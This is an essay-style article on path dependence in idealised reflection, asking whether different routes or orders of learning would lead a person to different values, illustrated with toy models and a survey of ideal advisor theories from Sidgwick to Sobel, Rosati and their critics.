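# Path dependence of idealised reflection: whether different routes to wisdom lead to different values

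## What idealised reflection is, and how the route could change the result

Idealised reflection is an imagined process in which a person gains knowledge, time, insight and self-control and then says what she values. Philosophers have used it since the nineteenth century to explain how someone can be mistaken about her own good. On many accounts, what is good for her, or what she should value, is what she would want after this reflection, even if she wants something else today. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, extended the idea to humanity as a whole. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree.

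There are many ways to become wiser, and a person can go through them in different orders. Reflection is path dependent if the same person would reach different end points depending on which steps she took or in what order. In that case, there may be no single answer to what she would want on reflection.

### Why anyone appeals to a wiser self

The usual starting point is a simple factual mistake. crazy88, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, and a co-author describe someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. She really wants the drink, but it would do her no good, and she would stop wanting it as soon as she learned what was in the glass. One might therefore say that what is valuable for her is what she would desire if she knew the facts. On ideal advisor theories, which refine this idea, a person's good is what a fully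 informed and rational version of her would want for her actual self.

The bleach case is easy because finding out what is in the glass changes only the woman's view of the glass. She still wants something to drink, and she leaves the glass alone whether she smells the bleach first or reads the label first.

Other corrections change what a person values for its own sake. Someone may care in this way about her standing in her profession and find, after a serious illness or a long argument with a friend, that she no longer does. She has not obviously corrected a factual mistake, as in the bleach example. To call her later view an improvement, one needs some account of what separates an improvement from a mere change.

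In a note, crazy88 and the co-author distinguish two ways to describe the improved person. Idealisation describes a perfected version of her by her qualities, such as logical omniscience and infinite speed of thought. Extrapolation starts from the person as she is and works out what she would be like after certain changes or experiences. An extrapolated person need not be perfect, and may be the same woman with one false belief removed. But her history always begins with the actual person, whereas idealisation puts no restriction on how the perfected version came to be.

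Only extrapolation, then, specifies a route, meaning a particular sequence of lessons, experiences and changes by which a person becomes wiser. Idealisation avoids the problem of path dependence only if its list of qualities fits just one set of values. Suppose two versions of the same woman could both be fully informed and perfectly rational and still care about different things. That description would not settle which version has authority over her, and the obvious way to choose between them would be to ask how each came about, which is again a question about routes.

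Suppose Ruth has inherited a house and plans to sell it and give away the money. She cannot decide between strangers abroad, whose lives the money could save, and the relatives and congregation she grew up among. When her own reasoning and her upbringing conflict, she gives them about equal weight. She could try to become wiser through rationality training or through religious teaching. In rationality training, she would practise spotting inconsistencies, checking her intuitions against numbers, and asking whether she would hold a belief if she had grown up somewhere else. In religious teaching, she would study old texts, attend to duties she never chose, and learn to be suspicious of her own cleverness. Each would give her something that people ordinarily call wisdom. Many real people combine the two without difficulty, and the example does not depend on any actual course or creed.

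### Four kinds of dependence

People who worry that reflection might lead anywhere often run together four different things.

The end point may depend on the starting person, which is different from path dependence. Ruth and her brother could take the same lessons in the same order and end up far apart because they began far apart. Someone who thinks that value is relative to a person will expect this, and will say that Ruth's good is different from her brother's. But it matters for convergence between people, meaning whether they arrive at the same values, and so for any proposal that relies on their agreeing.

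The end point may also depend on the order of the steps. Ruth takes both the training and the teaching, and the values she ends up with depend on which came first, even though she and the lessons are the same either way.

The result may also depend on the kind of steps. Ruth might take the training and never meet the religious teacher, or the reverse. A defender of idealised reflection can reply that a fully wise Ruth would have had every relevant lesson, so differences in kind disappear once reflection is complete. Even if this is right, differences in order remain, because anyone who learns as people do must still take the lessons in some order.

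Finally, the end point may depend on small accidents, such as whether Ruth slept badly, whether it rained, or whether she was in a mood to quarrel when she heard the argument. Nobody takes such accidents for reasons. One can argue that one kind of training is better than another, or that it ought to come first, but it would be odd to argue that Ruth's true values are the ones she would reach if she heard the decisive argument on a dry day. Accidents matter little if they only move her end point slightly, but they matter more if they decide which of two distant end points she reaches.

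### When order makes no difference

Some kinds of learning give the same result whatever order things are learned in. The clearest case is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs about matters of fact. A person states her confidence in a claim as odds for and against it, then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

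Suppose Ruth gives even odds, 1 to 1, to the claim that a certain charity does what it advertises. A favourable audit has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a hostile newspaper story has a ratio of 1/2. If she reads the audit first, she moves to 4 to 1 and then, after the story, to 2 to 1. If she reads the story first, she drops to 1 to 2 and then climbs to 2 to 1. Halfway through, she is confident on one route and doubtful on the other. She finishes with the same odds because both routes multiply her starting odds by the same two ratios, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

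The calculation assumes fixed ratios, but the result also holds when a ratio depends on what Ruth has already read. If a second audit merely copies the first, whichever one she reads first has a ratio of 4 and the other has a ratio of 1, so the total is again the same in both orders. As long as she draws all her ratios from a single consistent set of probabilities, she will always reach the same odds from the same total evidence.

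The order matters if reading one item changes how much weight Ruth gives the other. Suppose the audit makes her distrust newspapers so much that she then gives the story no weight, while the story doesn't change her trust in audits. She ends at odds of 4 to 1 if she reads the audit first and 2 to 1 if she reads the story first. No consistent set of probabilities gives both results, so a Bayesian can point to an error in her thinking.

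With values it is much harder to find the error. A lesson about what matters often carries with it a view about how to judge other such lessons. Rationality training teaches Ruth to be wary of claims that rest on authority, and the religious teacher's lessons rest partly on authority. Religious teaching makes her wary of clever arguments that lead people away from their obligations, and the training consists largely of clever arguments. Whichever she takes first changes the standard by which she judges what comes next. In the case of the charity there is also a fact about the money, which exists whatever Ruth thinks and which further evidence could bring to light. If her good just is what she would want at the end of reflection, no further fact of that sort stands outside the process to draw the two routes back together. (Philosophers who believe in value independent of anyone's attitudes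 will of course deny that she is in this position.)

The same point applies to how Ruth perceives things, before she judges them. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, a philosophical study of deep changes of outlook, opens with examples of people who think about the same thing in different ways. One person sees a drawing as a rabbit, while another sees it as a duck. One sees a situation in which friendship demands help, while another sees an opportunity. People can see things differently because their beliefs, values, interests and goals differ. So Ruth's two routes may not quite consist of "the same lessons in a different order". A parable that moves her if she hears it before the training may seem to her afterwards like an appeal to authority in the form of a story.

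### A toy model

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Let x be the weight Ruth gives her own reasoning when it conflicts with her tradition's teaching. At x = 1 she follows only her own reasoning, at x = 0 she follows only the tradition, and she starts at 0.5. Rationality training, R, moves x halfway from its current value to 1, and religious teaching, T, moves it halfway to 0.

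If she takes R and then T, she goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she takes T and then R, she goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.625. The order of the two lessons determines whether she ends above or below 0.5.

This is path dependence, but of a shallow sort. Starting from any x, R followed by T gives (x + 1)/4, and T followed by R gives (x + 2)/4. The two orders therefore always differ by 1/4, in favour of the lesson she heard last. If the two teachers keep taking turns, her starting point soon stops mattering, because each full round cuts its influence to a quarter of what it was. Who went first soon stops mattering too. On both routes she never settles, and ends up swinging between values close to 2/3 after each R and values close to 1/3 after each T.

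Now suppose Ruth has to find a lesson acceptable before it can move her. She accepts R only if x is at least 0.4, and T only if x is at most 0.6. Rules like these are plausible. *Conditional meta preferences*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, points out that many of people's wishes about their own wishes are conditional. Someone might want to adopt a philosophical position if she meets a very convincing argument for it, or to give up a cause if pursuing it leads to disasters. The post also describes a more awkward case, someone who would want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it but to drop it if most of her social group did.

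At 0.5 Ruth is open to both teachers. If R comes first, she moves to 0.75, which is above 0.6, so she no longer accepts T. Further training takes her to 0.875, then 0.9375, and on towards 1. If T comes first, she moves to 0.25, refuses R, and continues through 0.125 towards 0.

| Rule | First lesson | After the first | After the other lesson | If the two keep alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lesson moves her | R | 0.75 | 0.375 | swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 |
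| Every lesson moves her | T | 0.25 | 0.625 | swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 |
| She must accept a lesson first | R | 0.75 | 0.75 (refuses T) | approaches 1 |
| She must accept a lesson first | T | 0.25 | 0.25 (refuses R) | approaches 0 |

Both 1 and 0 are stable end points. A stable end point is a set of values that further reflection, by its own standards, would leave unchanged. At 1 Ruth refuses the teaching, at 0 she refuses the training, and in either case more of the other would not change her values.

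Under the same rules, the result can depend on the starting point, the order of the lessons or an accident. Anyone who starts above 0.6 refuses T and ends at 1, and anyone who starts below 0.4 ends at 0, whatever the order of the lessons. For someone who starts between 0.4 and 0.6, the first lesson determines the result, because R raises her to at least 0.7 and T lowers her to at most 0.3. An accident can also determine it. If Ruth is at 0.59 on the day the religious teacher calls, she accepts the lesson, falls to 0.295 and ends at 0. If a passing irritation raises her to 0.61 that morning, she turns the teacher away, takes the training the following week and ends at 1.

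If Ruth is more open-minded, a single early lesson no longer settles her values, but a run of lessons of the same kind still can. Suppose she accepts R whenever x is at least 0.2 and T whenever x is at most 0.8. If the lessons alternate, she never passes either limit, and the effect of their order fades as it did before. But two R lessons in a row put her at 0.875, and from then on she refuses T.

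In the model, Ruth can refuse a teacher's lesson without refusing to hear it. She may listen to all of it, understand it and remain unpersuaded. This matters because one could object that a person who won't listen has perhaps stopped reflecting, so that what she wants tells us little about her good. A theory of ideal reflection can require Ruth to hear every lesson, but it can't reasonably require every lesson to persuade her, since nobody thinks they all deserve to. A theorist who specifies which ones do has already taken a side between her two teachers.

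### Why self-approval does not choose between routes

Looking back, each later Ruth approves of the route that produced her. The Ruth who ends near 1 thinks that the training opened her eyes and that she was right to turn the teacher away. The Ruth who ends near 0 thinks that the teaching saved her from a kind of pride.

This is awkward for any test that asks only whether she is glad of the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should treat users whose preferences shift over time, contains a precise version of such a test. It defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, judging from her final preferences, still supports the course of change she went through. Her dissatisfaction is high if from that standpoint she would judge a readily available revision of the course preferable, and low if she stably endorses it. This measure can catch something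 important, namely the person who gets what she wants at each moment and regrets it later. It would not help Ruth choose. If she judges each course by the values she ends with, her dissatisfaction is low on both. (The paper offers the measure as a constraint with a tolerance, which is a more modest job than picking a winner.)

One could instead set the conditions of good reflection in advance and use them to choose the route. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a call for joint research across several disciplines, lists the usual conditions: rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time to ponder. It notes that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. If that is right, reflection can change the standard for reflection. Ruth would put consistency high on her list of conditions if she were near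 1, but near 0 she might ask for humility or a teacher. Holding her to the conditions she accepted at the start does not settle the matter either, because at 0.5 her rules of acceptance allow either lesson.

Perhaps only the changes that Ruth brings about herself should count, and not those that merely happen to her. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) writes in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that new values must be either continuous with the old ones or discontinuous with them. If they are continuous, the person is only working out the implications of who she already was. If they are discontinuous, because they contradict the old values or have little to do with them, she changes, but the change is not her own doing.

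Ruth's case shows that the first half of this dilemma rules out little. She began with some respect for both her own reasoning and her tradition, so both routes work out the implications of something she already valued. Callard's own solution is that the dependence between old and new values may be teleological, meaning that the self a person is trying to become sets the standard for the self she is now. That may well be the right account of how someone can aim at values she does not yet have, but it does not settle the present problem, because there are two possible later selves and each would set its own standard.

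### Reflective equilibrium, and the question it leaves open

The best-known account of where moral reflection should end is reflective equilibrium, a term that the philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person reaches it by adjusting her particular judgements and her general principles until they fit each other. Suppose Ruth starts with the principle that money should go where it does the most good, but is also sure that she owes her ailing father more than she owes a stranger. She can weaken the principle to allow for special ties, or give up the judgement as a prejudice in favour of people she happens to know. Either change will unsettle other beliefs, so she keeps adjusting until nothing conflicts. Much of the method's appeal is that both principles and judgements are open to revision, but this also means that it does not dictate which should give way. Ruth may choose differently after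 rationality training than after time with her religious teacher, and either choice might lead to a state in which everything fits. A reflective equilibrium is one sort of stable end point, but fit alone does not guarantee that there is only one such equilibrium.

The question of what a person would want on reflection may have one answer, several, or none. It has one if her routes converge, or if one route has a better claim than the others to represent her values. If she has several stable end points with equal claims, "what she would want" refers to a set of answers, and someone still has to decide what to do when they conflict. It has no answer if her reflection never settles, or if what decides its end point is so trivial that it would be strange to call the result her values. The toy model can produce all three outcomes with only a change to the starting weight or the rule for accepting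 lessons. It is harder to find out which outcome real people resemble, and whether a better account of reflection could rule out the other two.

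## The first theories of the ideal self and the objections to them, 1874 to 1995

Philosophers have explained a person's good in terms of an improved version of her since at least 1874, when the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the idea in *The Methods of Ethics*. Over the next 120 years, others revised his description of the improved self, usually to avoid a difficulty in an earlier version. Some of their descriptions include a route to becoming that self, though routes were not their main concern. Nearly all of the theories require the improved self to give one answer about what is good for the person.

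### From a perfect forecast to an ideal advisor

Sidgwick, whom crazy88 and the co-author quote, suggested that a man's future good is "what he would now desire" if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every action open to him. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes another passage, in which Sidgwick asks for a forecast that is "emotional as well as intellectual". The man has to know how each future would feel as well as what would happen in it.

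The word "now" implies that Sidgwick's improved man has not lived through any of the futures he foresees. He keeps his present temperament and adds a forecast to it. There is one result because only one forecast is correct and only one man, at one moment, reacts to it. He also can't take different routes to that result, since he receives the whole forecast at once. Sidgwick did not in the end accept this as a definition of a person's good, but later writers adopted it, and a century passed before critics asked whether anyone could take in such a forecast and remain the same person.

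John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), identified a person's good with the whole plan of life she would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and having considered what it would be like to carry out each plan. His theory does not require a single best plan. Rosati (1995), who criticises the theories of Rawls and others, allows that several lives may tie for best under them. A tie is much less troubling than path dependence. If Ruth, on reflection, finds two plans equally good, she can take either without regret. With path dependence, she might reflect by either of two routes and, after each, reject the plan she would have chosen after the other.

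In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt replaced the general idea of reflection with a specific procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a person draws on the accepted science of her day, other factual claims supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. She then represents to herself, repeatedly and vividly, every item that might affect one of her desires. Whatever she would still desire afterwards is rational for her to desire, and Brandt proposed defining "good" as what is rational to desire in this sense. He called the reflection "value-free" because it adds only facts and logic, and nobody tells her what she ought to want.

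Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child. He repeatedly pictures how ordinary dogs behave and how rarely they bite. Under Brandt's test, his aversion is irrational if it fades and rational if it survives. The test applies to one desire at a time. Brandt expected it to give a definite result because he thought repeated contact with the facts would either weaken a desire or leave it alone, and that which of these happens is a matter of fact about the person.

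Adrian Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that Brandt's procedure embodies particular values, placing the cognitive above the intuitive and emotional, and self-scrutiny above spontaneous expression. Piper does not count this as a fault, since she thinks rational dialogue is impossible without some such values. But it means that Brandt had already chosen a kind of route, one much more like Ruth's rationality training than her religious teaching.

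Brandt wanted to keep "some touch with reality", so he counted a desire as irrational only if the repeated exercises would actually diminish it, not if one could merely conceive of them doing so. Piper also objects that "would actually" is still a claim about something that has not happened. A further difficulty for the problem of routes is that the exercises could be done in many orders and at many speeds, and there may be a separate fact about what each version would do to the man's aversion.

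Peter Railton's theory, published in 1986, responded to a different kind of problem. crazy88 and the co-author give the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema and needs to look up when the film starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and doesn't want to look it up. If her good were whatever that self wanted for itself, looking up the time would do her no good, which is absurd. Railton's solution was to ask the informed self for advice. On his view, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends. Rosati later called theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

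Railton's own example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. Railton held that this advice rests on ordinary facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances. Those facts stay the same whoever examines them and in whatever order, which is a reason to expect one answer. But the example is easy because Lonnie wants to feel better both before and after he is informed, so the advisor only corrects his choice of drink. Ruth's advisor would have to say what she should care about in the first place.

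All these theories are attractive partly because they tie a person's good to something in her. Loeb criticises the theories in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), but he calls the appeal of this link undeniable. He asks why someone would take an interest in her good if it had nothing to do with her motivations. Railton likewise wanted to avoid an "intolerably alienating" account, on which a person's good might not move her even after she understood it. This aim limits how far a theorist can perfect the advisor, because an advisor who kept nothing of Ruth would be as alien to her as an external standard.

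### Lewis, Smith and agreement between people

The theories so far concern a person's own good. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston discussed a broader kind of theory, which analyses value in terms of people's disposition to respond favourably to a thing in suitable conditions. Such theories are often compared to an account of colour on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to normal viewers in good light.

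Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then asked, among other things, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Sobel reads him as requiring completely accurate powers of imagination, but not knowledge of every truth. Someone deciding whether a monk's life is worth having must be able to imagine living it, but doesn't need to know about the monastery's finances.

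The "we" in the definition makes it more demanding than Sidgwick's, because everyone who counts as "we" must reach the same answer, whereas Sidgwick's requires only that each person reach one answer. The definition doesn't guarantee that they will agree. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) calls this a recurring problem for dispositional theories. If people don't share the disposition, the theorist can say that nothing is a value, or that different groups have different values. Either answer has a drawback, and the same choice arises within one life if Ruth's two later selves imagine everything accurately and still value different things.

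Smith took the opposite view in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. He regarded this convergence as part of what it means to talk about reasons. When two people argue about what there is reason to do, they think they disagree about the same thing, which would make no sense if each had only her own reasons. If fully rational people would not converge, then on his account there are no such reasons.

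Smith's claim is stronger than solving Ruth's problem requires. If all fully rational people would agree, then two fully rational versions of Ruth would agree too, whichever lesson each took first. Two fully rational Ruths who disagreed would therefore refute his claim.

His argument from the meaning of "reason" shows at most what people presuppose, and they could be wrong. He pointed to history as evidence that convergence would really happen. People once disagreed bitterly about slavery and the standing of women, and argument helped bring many of them to agree. He thought that poor conditions for reflection can explain much of the remaining disagreement, for instance when people take their moral beliefs from a religious authority instead of thinking freely with others.

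The historical cases show that people who reflect together can come to agree. The people in them were arguing with one another, often in the same country and the same newspapers, so the cases are much weaker evidence that people who reflected separately, by different methods, would have agreed. Smith's explanation also fits only some religious disagreement. It applies to someone who obeys a teacher's orders, but not obviously to Ruth, who listens to the teacher, thinks about what she hears and is persuaded.

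### One set of facts, several ways to picture it

Velleman's objection to Brandt is that facts affect a person's desires only through the way she represents them, whether in words, figures or images. Different representations of the same facts can affect her desires differently. Brandt's procedure specifies which facts she should use and requires her to make them vivid, but it doesn't specify which vivid representation to use.

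Suppose that Ruth's money could prevent twenty deaths in a district of a hundred thousand people. She can think of this as a small change in the district's death rate. She can picture one of the twenty as a particular child and remind herself that there are nineteen more. Or she can picture the district ten years later, with twenty people living there who would otherwise be dead. None of these pictures is false. But she may decide that her relatives need the money more if she thinks about the death rate, and be unable to think about her relatives at all if she pictures the child.

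Brandt could ask her to use every accurate representation, but she would then need to know how often to repeat each one. Equal repetition is fair only if there is some natural way to count them, and it is unclear, for example, whether a picture of the child on Monday counts as different from a picture of the same child on Tuesday. The order could also begin to matter if picturing the child first made the figures seem cold. Velleman's objection does not depend on order. It arises even with a single representation, because another one might have had a different effect. Of the four kinds of dependence, it concerns the kind of step, and order becomes relevant only with the attempted repair.

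Sobel's 2009 account of why theorists idealise partly answers Velleman's objection. He thinks idealising is meant to show a person what an option would really be like, so that she desires the option itself and not something she falsely imagines. This aim favours whichever representation comes closest to the experience. It would work well for someone who wonders whether she would enjoy living by the sea, but it helps less with the twenty deaths, because Ruth will not witness them under either plan, and neither the statistic nor the child represents her own future. The objection therefore keeps most of its force where people's values concern something other than their own experience.

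### Lives that have to be lived

Sobel made the most detailed attack in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), concluding that the approach is "unworkable". His argument rests on two claims. The first is that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, because even the longest description leaves out what it is like to live them. The second is that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias.

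His example, which he recalls in the 2009 paper, is a first kiss. A fully informed person would have to know what each of her possible first kisses would be like. But after one kiss, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Which one she experiences as a first kiss therefore depends on the order in which she has them.

gwern, another contributor to LessWrong, lays out the structure of the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. Either the idealised self lives the possible lives or she does not. If she does not, then on Sobel's view she lacks information that she needs. If she does, she either goes through them one after another and keeps her memories, which gwern calls the serial version, or she forgets each life before the next.

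In the serial version, order can decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth would value a musician's life at 8 and a farmer's at 6 if she came to each fresh. Suppose also that she cannot help comparing lives, and marks each one down by half the value of any she already remembers. If she lives as a musician first, she gives music 8 and farming 2 (6 minus 4). If she farms first, she gives farming 6 and music 5 (8 minus 3). She prefers whichever life she lived first, though she has lived both in full each time. This is path dependence in the strict sense, and it arises from ordinary comparison with a remembered life. Ten lives could be lived in 3,628,800 different orders.

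Sobel therefore considered a second version, the amnesia model, as the most plausible way for an idealised person to gain the experience she needs. Ruth lives the musician's life from beginning to end. A procedure then removes every memory of it, so that she starts the farmer's life as if she had never been a musician. She forgets that life too, and continues until she has lived all the lives open to her. She then regains all the memories at once and judges which life would be best for the actual Ruth.

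Forgetting removes the effect of order. In the invented example, she starts each life with no memory of the other, so she rates music 8 and farming 6 whichever she tries first. If the model worked, it would resolve both path dependence and Sobel's worry about information, but Sobel argued that it does not work.

### Four objections to the well-informed self

Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that a person's way of evaluating things changes over her life, and the views of her fully informed self would change too. She therefore has a series of advisors, one for each moment, and some of them may give conflicting advice. Choosing one, say the advisor for her forty-third birthday, would be arbitrary. The claim that they would all agree is substantial and needs an argument.

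The remaining option is to combine them, but this requires a way of weighing one self's preferences against another's. Suppose that Ruth's advisor at 30 gives selling the house 10 points and keeping it 6, while her advisor at 60 gives selling 2 and keeping 5. Adding the points gives 12 for selling and 11 for keeping. But nothing says that a point means the same at both ages. If the older advisor's points count double, the totals become 14 and 16, and Ruth should keep the house. As crazy88 and the co-author note, this is the old problem of comparing different people's well-being, moved inside a single person. (They go on to suggest simulating several selves and letting them vote and bargain, a proposal with its own history from 2009.)

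Ruth's advisors differ because they start from Ruth at different ages, not because of the order of her experiences, so this is closer to dependence on the starting person. A theorist could follow Sidgwick, accept only what Ruth would want now, and disregard the other advisors. But Ruth will have to live with the decision later, and it is hard to say why her present outlook should settle what is good for her at 60.

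The next objection to the amnesia model is that suddenly remembering a life, from a very different outlook, may be quite unlike living it. Ruth, for example, might live once as a devout member of her congregation and once as a sceptic. When her memories return, she remembers the prayers of one life together with the sceptic's reasons for thinking that nobody heard them, which she did not have while she was praying. She now has to judge both lives from an outlook that belongs to neither, and may be unable to evaluate either of them properly.

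This objection concerns the combination of memories, so it would hold even if every possible order of lives led to the same final state. The amnesia prevents one life from colouring another while Ruth is living them, but to compare the lives she must remember them together, and then they can colour each other. Having each Ruth score her life before she forgets it, so that the final Ruth need only read the scores, would bring back the problem of comparing points given by Ruths with different outlooks.

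Sobel's third objection is that the process might drive Ruth insane. A defender can stipulate that the idealised Ruth stays sane. crazy88 and the co-author answer that any version of Ruth similar enough to her to set the standard for her good may be one who would go mad, in which case nobody who could set that standard would fit the stipulation. This seems to be the weaker of the two objections to the amnesia model, since it rests on a guess about what a human mind could bear. But it does show that each such limit a theorist removes by stipulation makes the advisor less like Ruth, whose good is in question.

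The last of the four is the "better off dead" objection. The advisor has known a perfected existence, so she may think the actual Ruth's life is so limited that Ruth would be better off dead. This judgement might reflect only the contrast between the two lives. Similarly, someone who has suffered severe mental damage in an accident may judge their life afterwards by what they have lost, even if someone who had never known anything else would find the same life well worth living. Sobel's point is only that this advisor may recommend death for the wrong reason, not that no advisor could ever rightly recommend it.

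Order plays a small part in this objection. The contrast arises because the advisor becomes ideal before she looks back at the ordinary life. But an advisor must always become ideal before giving ideal advice, so rearranging the earlier steps would not help. gwern dismisses this objection and the one about insanity as obvious anthropomorphism, meaning that they attribute human weaknesses to an ideal judge. That is fair if the judge can be any sort of being, but less fair when applied to Railton's theory, in which the judge has to be a version of Ruth.

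These objections rest on a general claim, which Murphy (1999) quotes from Sobel's paper, that people value things as they do largely because of the limitations that the theories remove from the ideal self. Ruth cares about her congregation partly because she has had one life, in one place, with a limited number of people. A version of her who had lived everywhere might understand that attachment perfectly but no longer have it.

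### The advisor who has become someone else

Rosati made this kind of change the centre of her criticism. Norlin (1995), in a review that appeared soon after her paper, separates her two arguments. The first is about the advisor's authority. To understand all of a person's options, an advisor needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. To grasp the discomfort this causes, her advisor has to feel for the friends, and may then want her to be kinder. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she seems to have no reason to care what this more sympathetic person wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

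Rosati's second argument is that there may be no coherent advisor to consult. Choosing between lives differs from choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream because a life can change the tastes of the person who lives it, while eating an ice cream does not. A life of sympathetic attention to others develops sensibilities that a life of resolute obtuseness would stifle. Normal people must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable, "chameleon-like" in Norlin's phrase, that she would have no settled personality from which to prefer one of them.

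The difficulty is the same whether the advisor acquires the two sets of sensibilities one after the other, in either order, or at the same time. She needs each set to understand one of the lives, and a further standpoint from which to choose between them. If she has no such standpoint, she cannot answer. If she has one, it favours certain sensibilities over others, and one can ask where it came from. The route matters only to that question, because an advisor who learned sympathy first might keep it as her standard, and one who began with obtuseness might keep obtuseness.

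Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved such an advisor impossible, and thinks she has shown only that one is hard to imagine. This seems right. Many people can appreciate two ways of life that they could not combine, and a novelist can make a reader see what is attractive in both. But the defender needs an advisor who can also rank the two lives with an authority that Ruth would recognise, and appreciating each life does not by itself produce a ranking.

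Loeb reached a similar conclusion on more practical grounds. According to gwern's summary, he pointed out that learning enough would take lifetimes, and that a person's judgements could keep changing as she learned more. Brandt had limited the information to the science of the person's day, but Loeb thought this would make her good implausibly relative, since it might have been different had she been born fifty years later. The same facts can also leave more than one set of preferences open, so a theorist who appeals to "all the facts" still needs to say how the person will respond to them.

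A person could form different preferences depending on the order in which she learns the facts, if early facts change how she responds to later ones. Her preferences could also depend on how she represents the facts or on her state of mind when she considers them. Loeb's conclusion does not require a particular cause, which makes it the broadest of the objections. It is also the easiest to resist in a given case, because a defender can always ask which feature is supposed to produce the second set of preferences.

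gwern's reply to Loeb is that such problems arise for human learners and would not trouble a sufficiently powerful agent. Loeb had appealed to the laws of psychology, which an agent of that kind would break. gwern answers that these are not laws in any strict sense, since physics allows many other kinds of mind. That may be true, but it only shows that some mind could hold all the information. Whether that mind could still speak for Ruth is the question that Rosati had already asked.

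### What the defenders replied

Some defenders deny that a person must live a life to judge it. In a 2006 doctoral thesis that gwern discusses, Anton Tupa argued that the advisor can evaluate a life without adopting its point of view. He thought propositional knowledge, the kind one can state in sentences, is enough, and doubted that knowing what a life is like is "evaluative in any important sense". Lewis's reliance on accurate imagination is a less extreme way to avoid the serial and amnesia models. If either is right, Ruth need not go through her possible lives in any order, and the first-kiss problem disappears.

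This reply is strong when her basic concerns are already in place, as Lonnie's were, but weaker when she hopes to discover new ones. If she learns about the religious life only as a list of facts and judges it by what she cares about today, it will not change her, so the order in which she learns cannot matter. But then she also loses the chance to find out that she was wrong about what is important. If imagining the life does change what she cares about, then imagining it is itself an experience, and the order in which she imagines different lives could matter.

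Beaulieu replied to Rosati in a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. According to gwern, he held that enough memory would allow a person to appreciate differing viewpoints, and that changes in her desires as she learns are welcome. Rosati had objected that the theories identify a person with her current motivations and so ignore her ideals about what sort of person to be, but Beaulieu answered that those ideals are themselves part of her motivations. A woman who lacks empathy but wants it can therefore recognise the authority of a more sympathetic advisor. This repairs the argument about authority for her, but not for a woman who is content as she is, or for Ruth, whose ideals give some support to each of two advisors.

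Other replies demand less precision. In a 2006 master's thesis, Stephen Campbell had the advisor compare lives two at a time, using a points system to handle ties and circular rankings (A above B, B above C, C above A). He wanted the ranking to be accurate even if it was not perfectly precise, and observed that people manage to compare ice creams without perfect precision. gwern argues that Sobel assumed the judge must never make a mistake. To show that this asks too much, gwern uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no single procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If lives are treated as programs and goodness as such a property, no judge could evaluate every life. But the same reasoning would defeat almost any moral system, since one can invent a bomb that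 goes off when a certain program halts. gwern concludes that the argument therefore proves too much, and that the judge may be allowed to err.

The reply works against the demand for perfect knowledge, but it does not deal with advisors who know the same facts and disagree. One of them can be mistaken only if there is a right answer that she has missed, and on these theories the right answer is whatever the advisor would want. crazy88 and the co-author distinguish between using the ideal self to define a person's good and using it only as a method for finding out what is good. A definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas a method can sometimes be wrong and still be useful. Sidgwick's, Railton's and Lewis's formulas are all definitions, so they must meet the stricter requirement.

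A reader called torekp, commenting on gwern's outline, suggested that a definition need not settle every case. A good definition of baldness should leave it undecided whether some people are bald, and similarly, if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life while others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. This is probably the best answer to the charge that the theories are incomplete. How much the incompleteness weakens them depends on how often the versions disagree. A few undecided cases would do little harm, but if the versions disagreed about most of the large choices in a life, such as whether to stay in a religion, the theory would give little guidance where people most want it.

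By 2009 Sobel himself had moved towards defending informed-desire accounts. In a reply to the philosopher David Enoch, who had asked why anyone should idealise at all, he called them the most plausible theory of well-being available, though he said that serious criticisms remained. His example was a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting, and they can do this without knowing in advance which flavour ought to come out best.

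These precautions closely match the remedies for path dependence, with cleaning the palate serving the same purpose as the amnesia. Varying the order lets the testers average out its effects, which also works in the example of the two lives. Over both orders, music averages 6.5 and farming 4, so music wins, as it would if Ruth met each life fresh. But averaging gives the right result here because the example assumes that 8 and 6 are her real responses and that the comparison distorts them. If a life changes what a person cares about, rather than just spoiling her taste for the next one, there may be no undistorted response to recover. Averaging over the two later Ruths would then produce a compromise that neither would recognise as what she wants.

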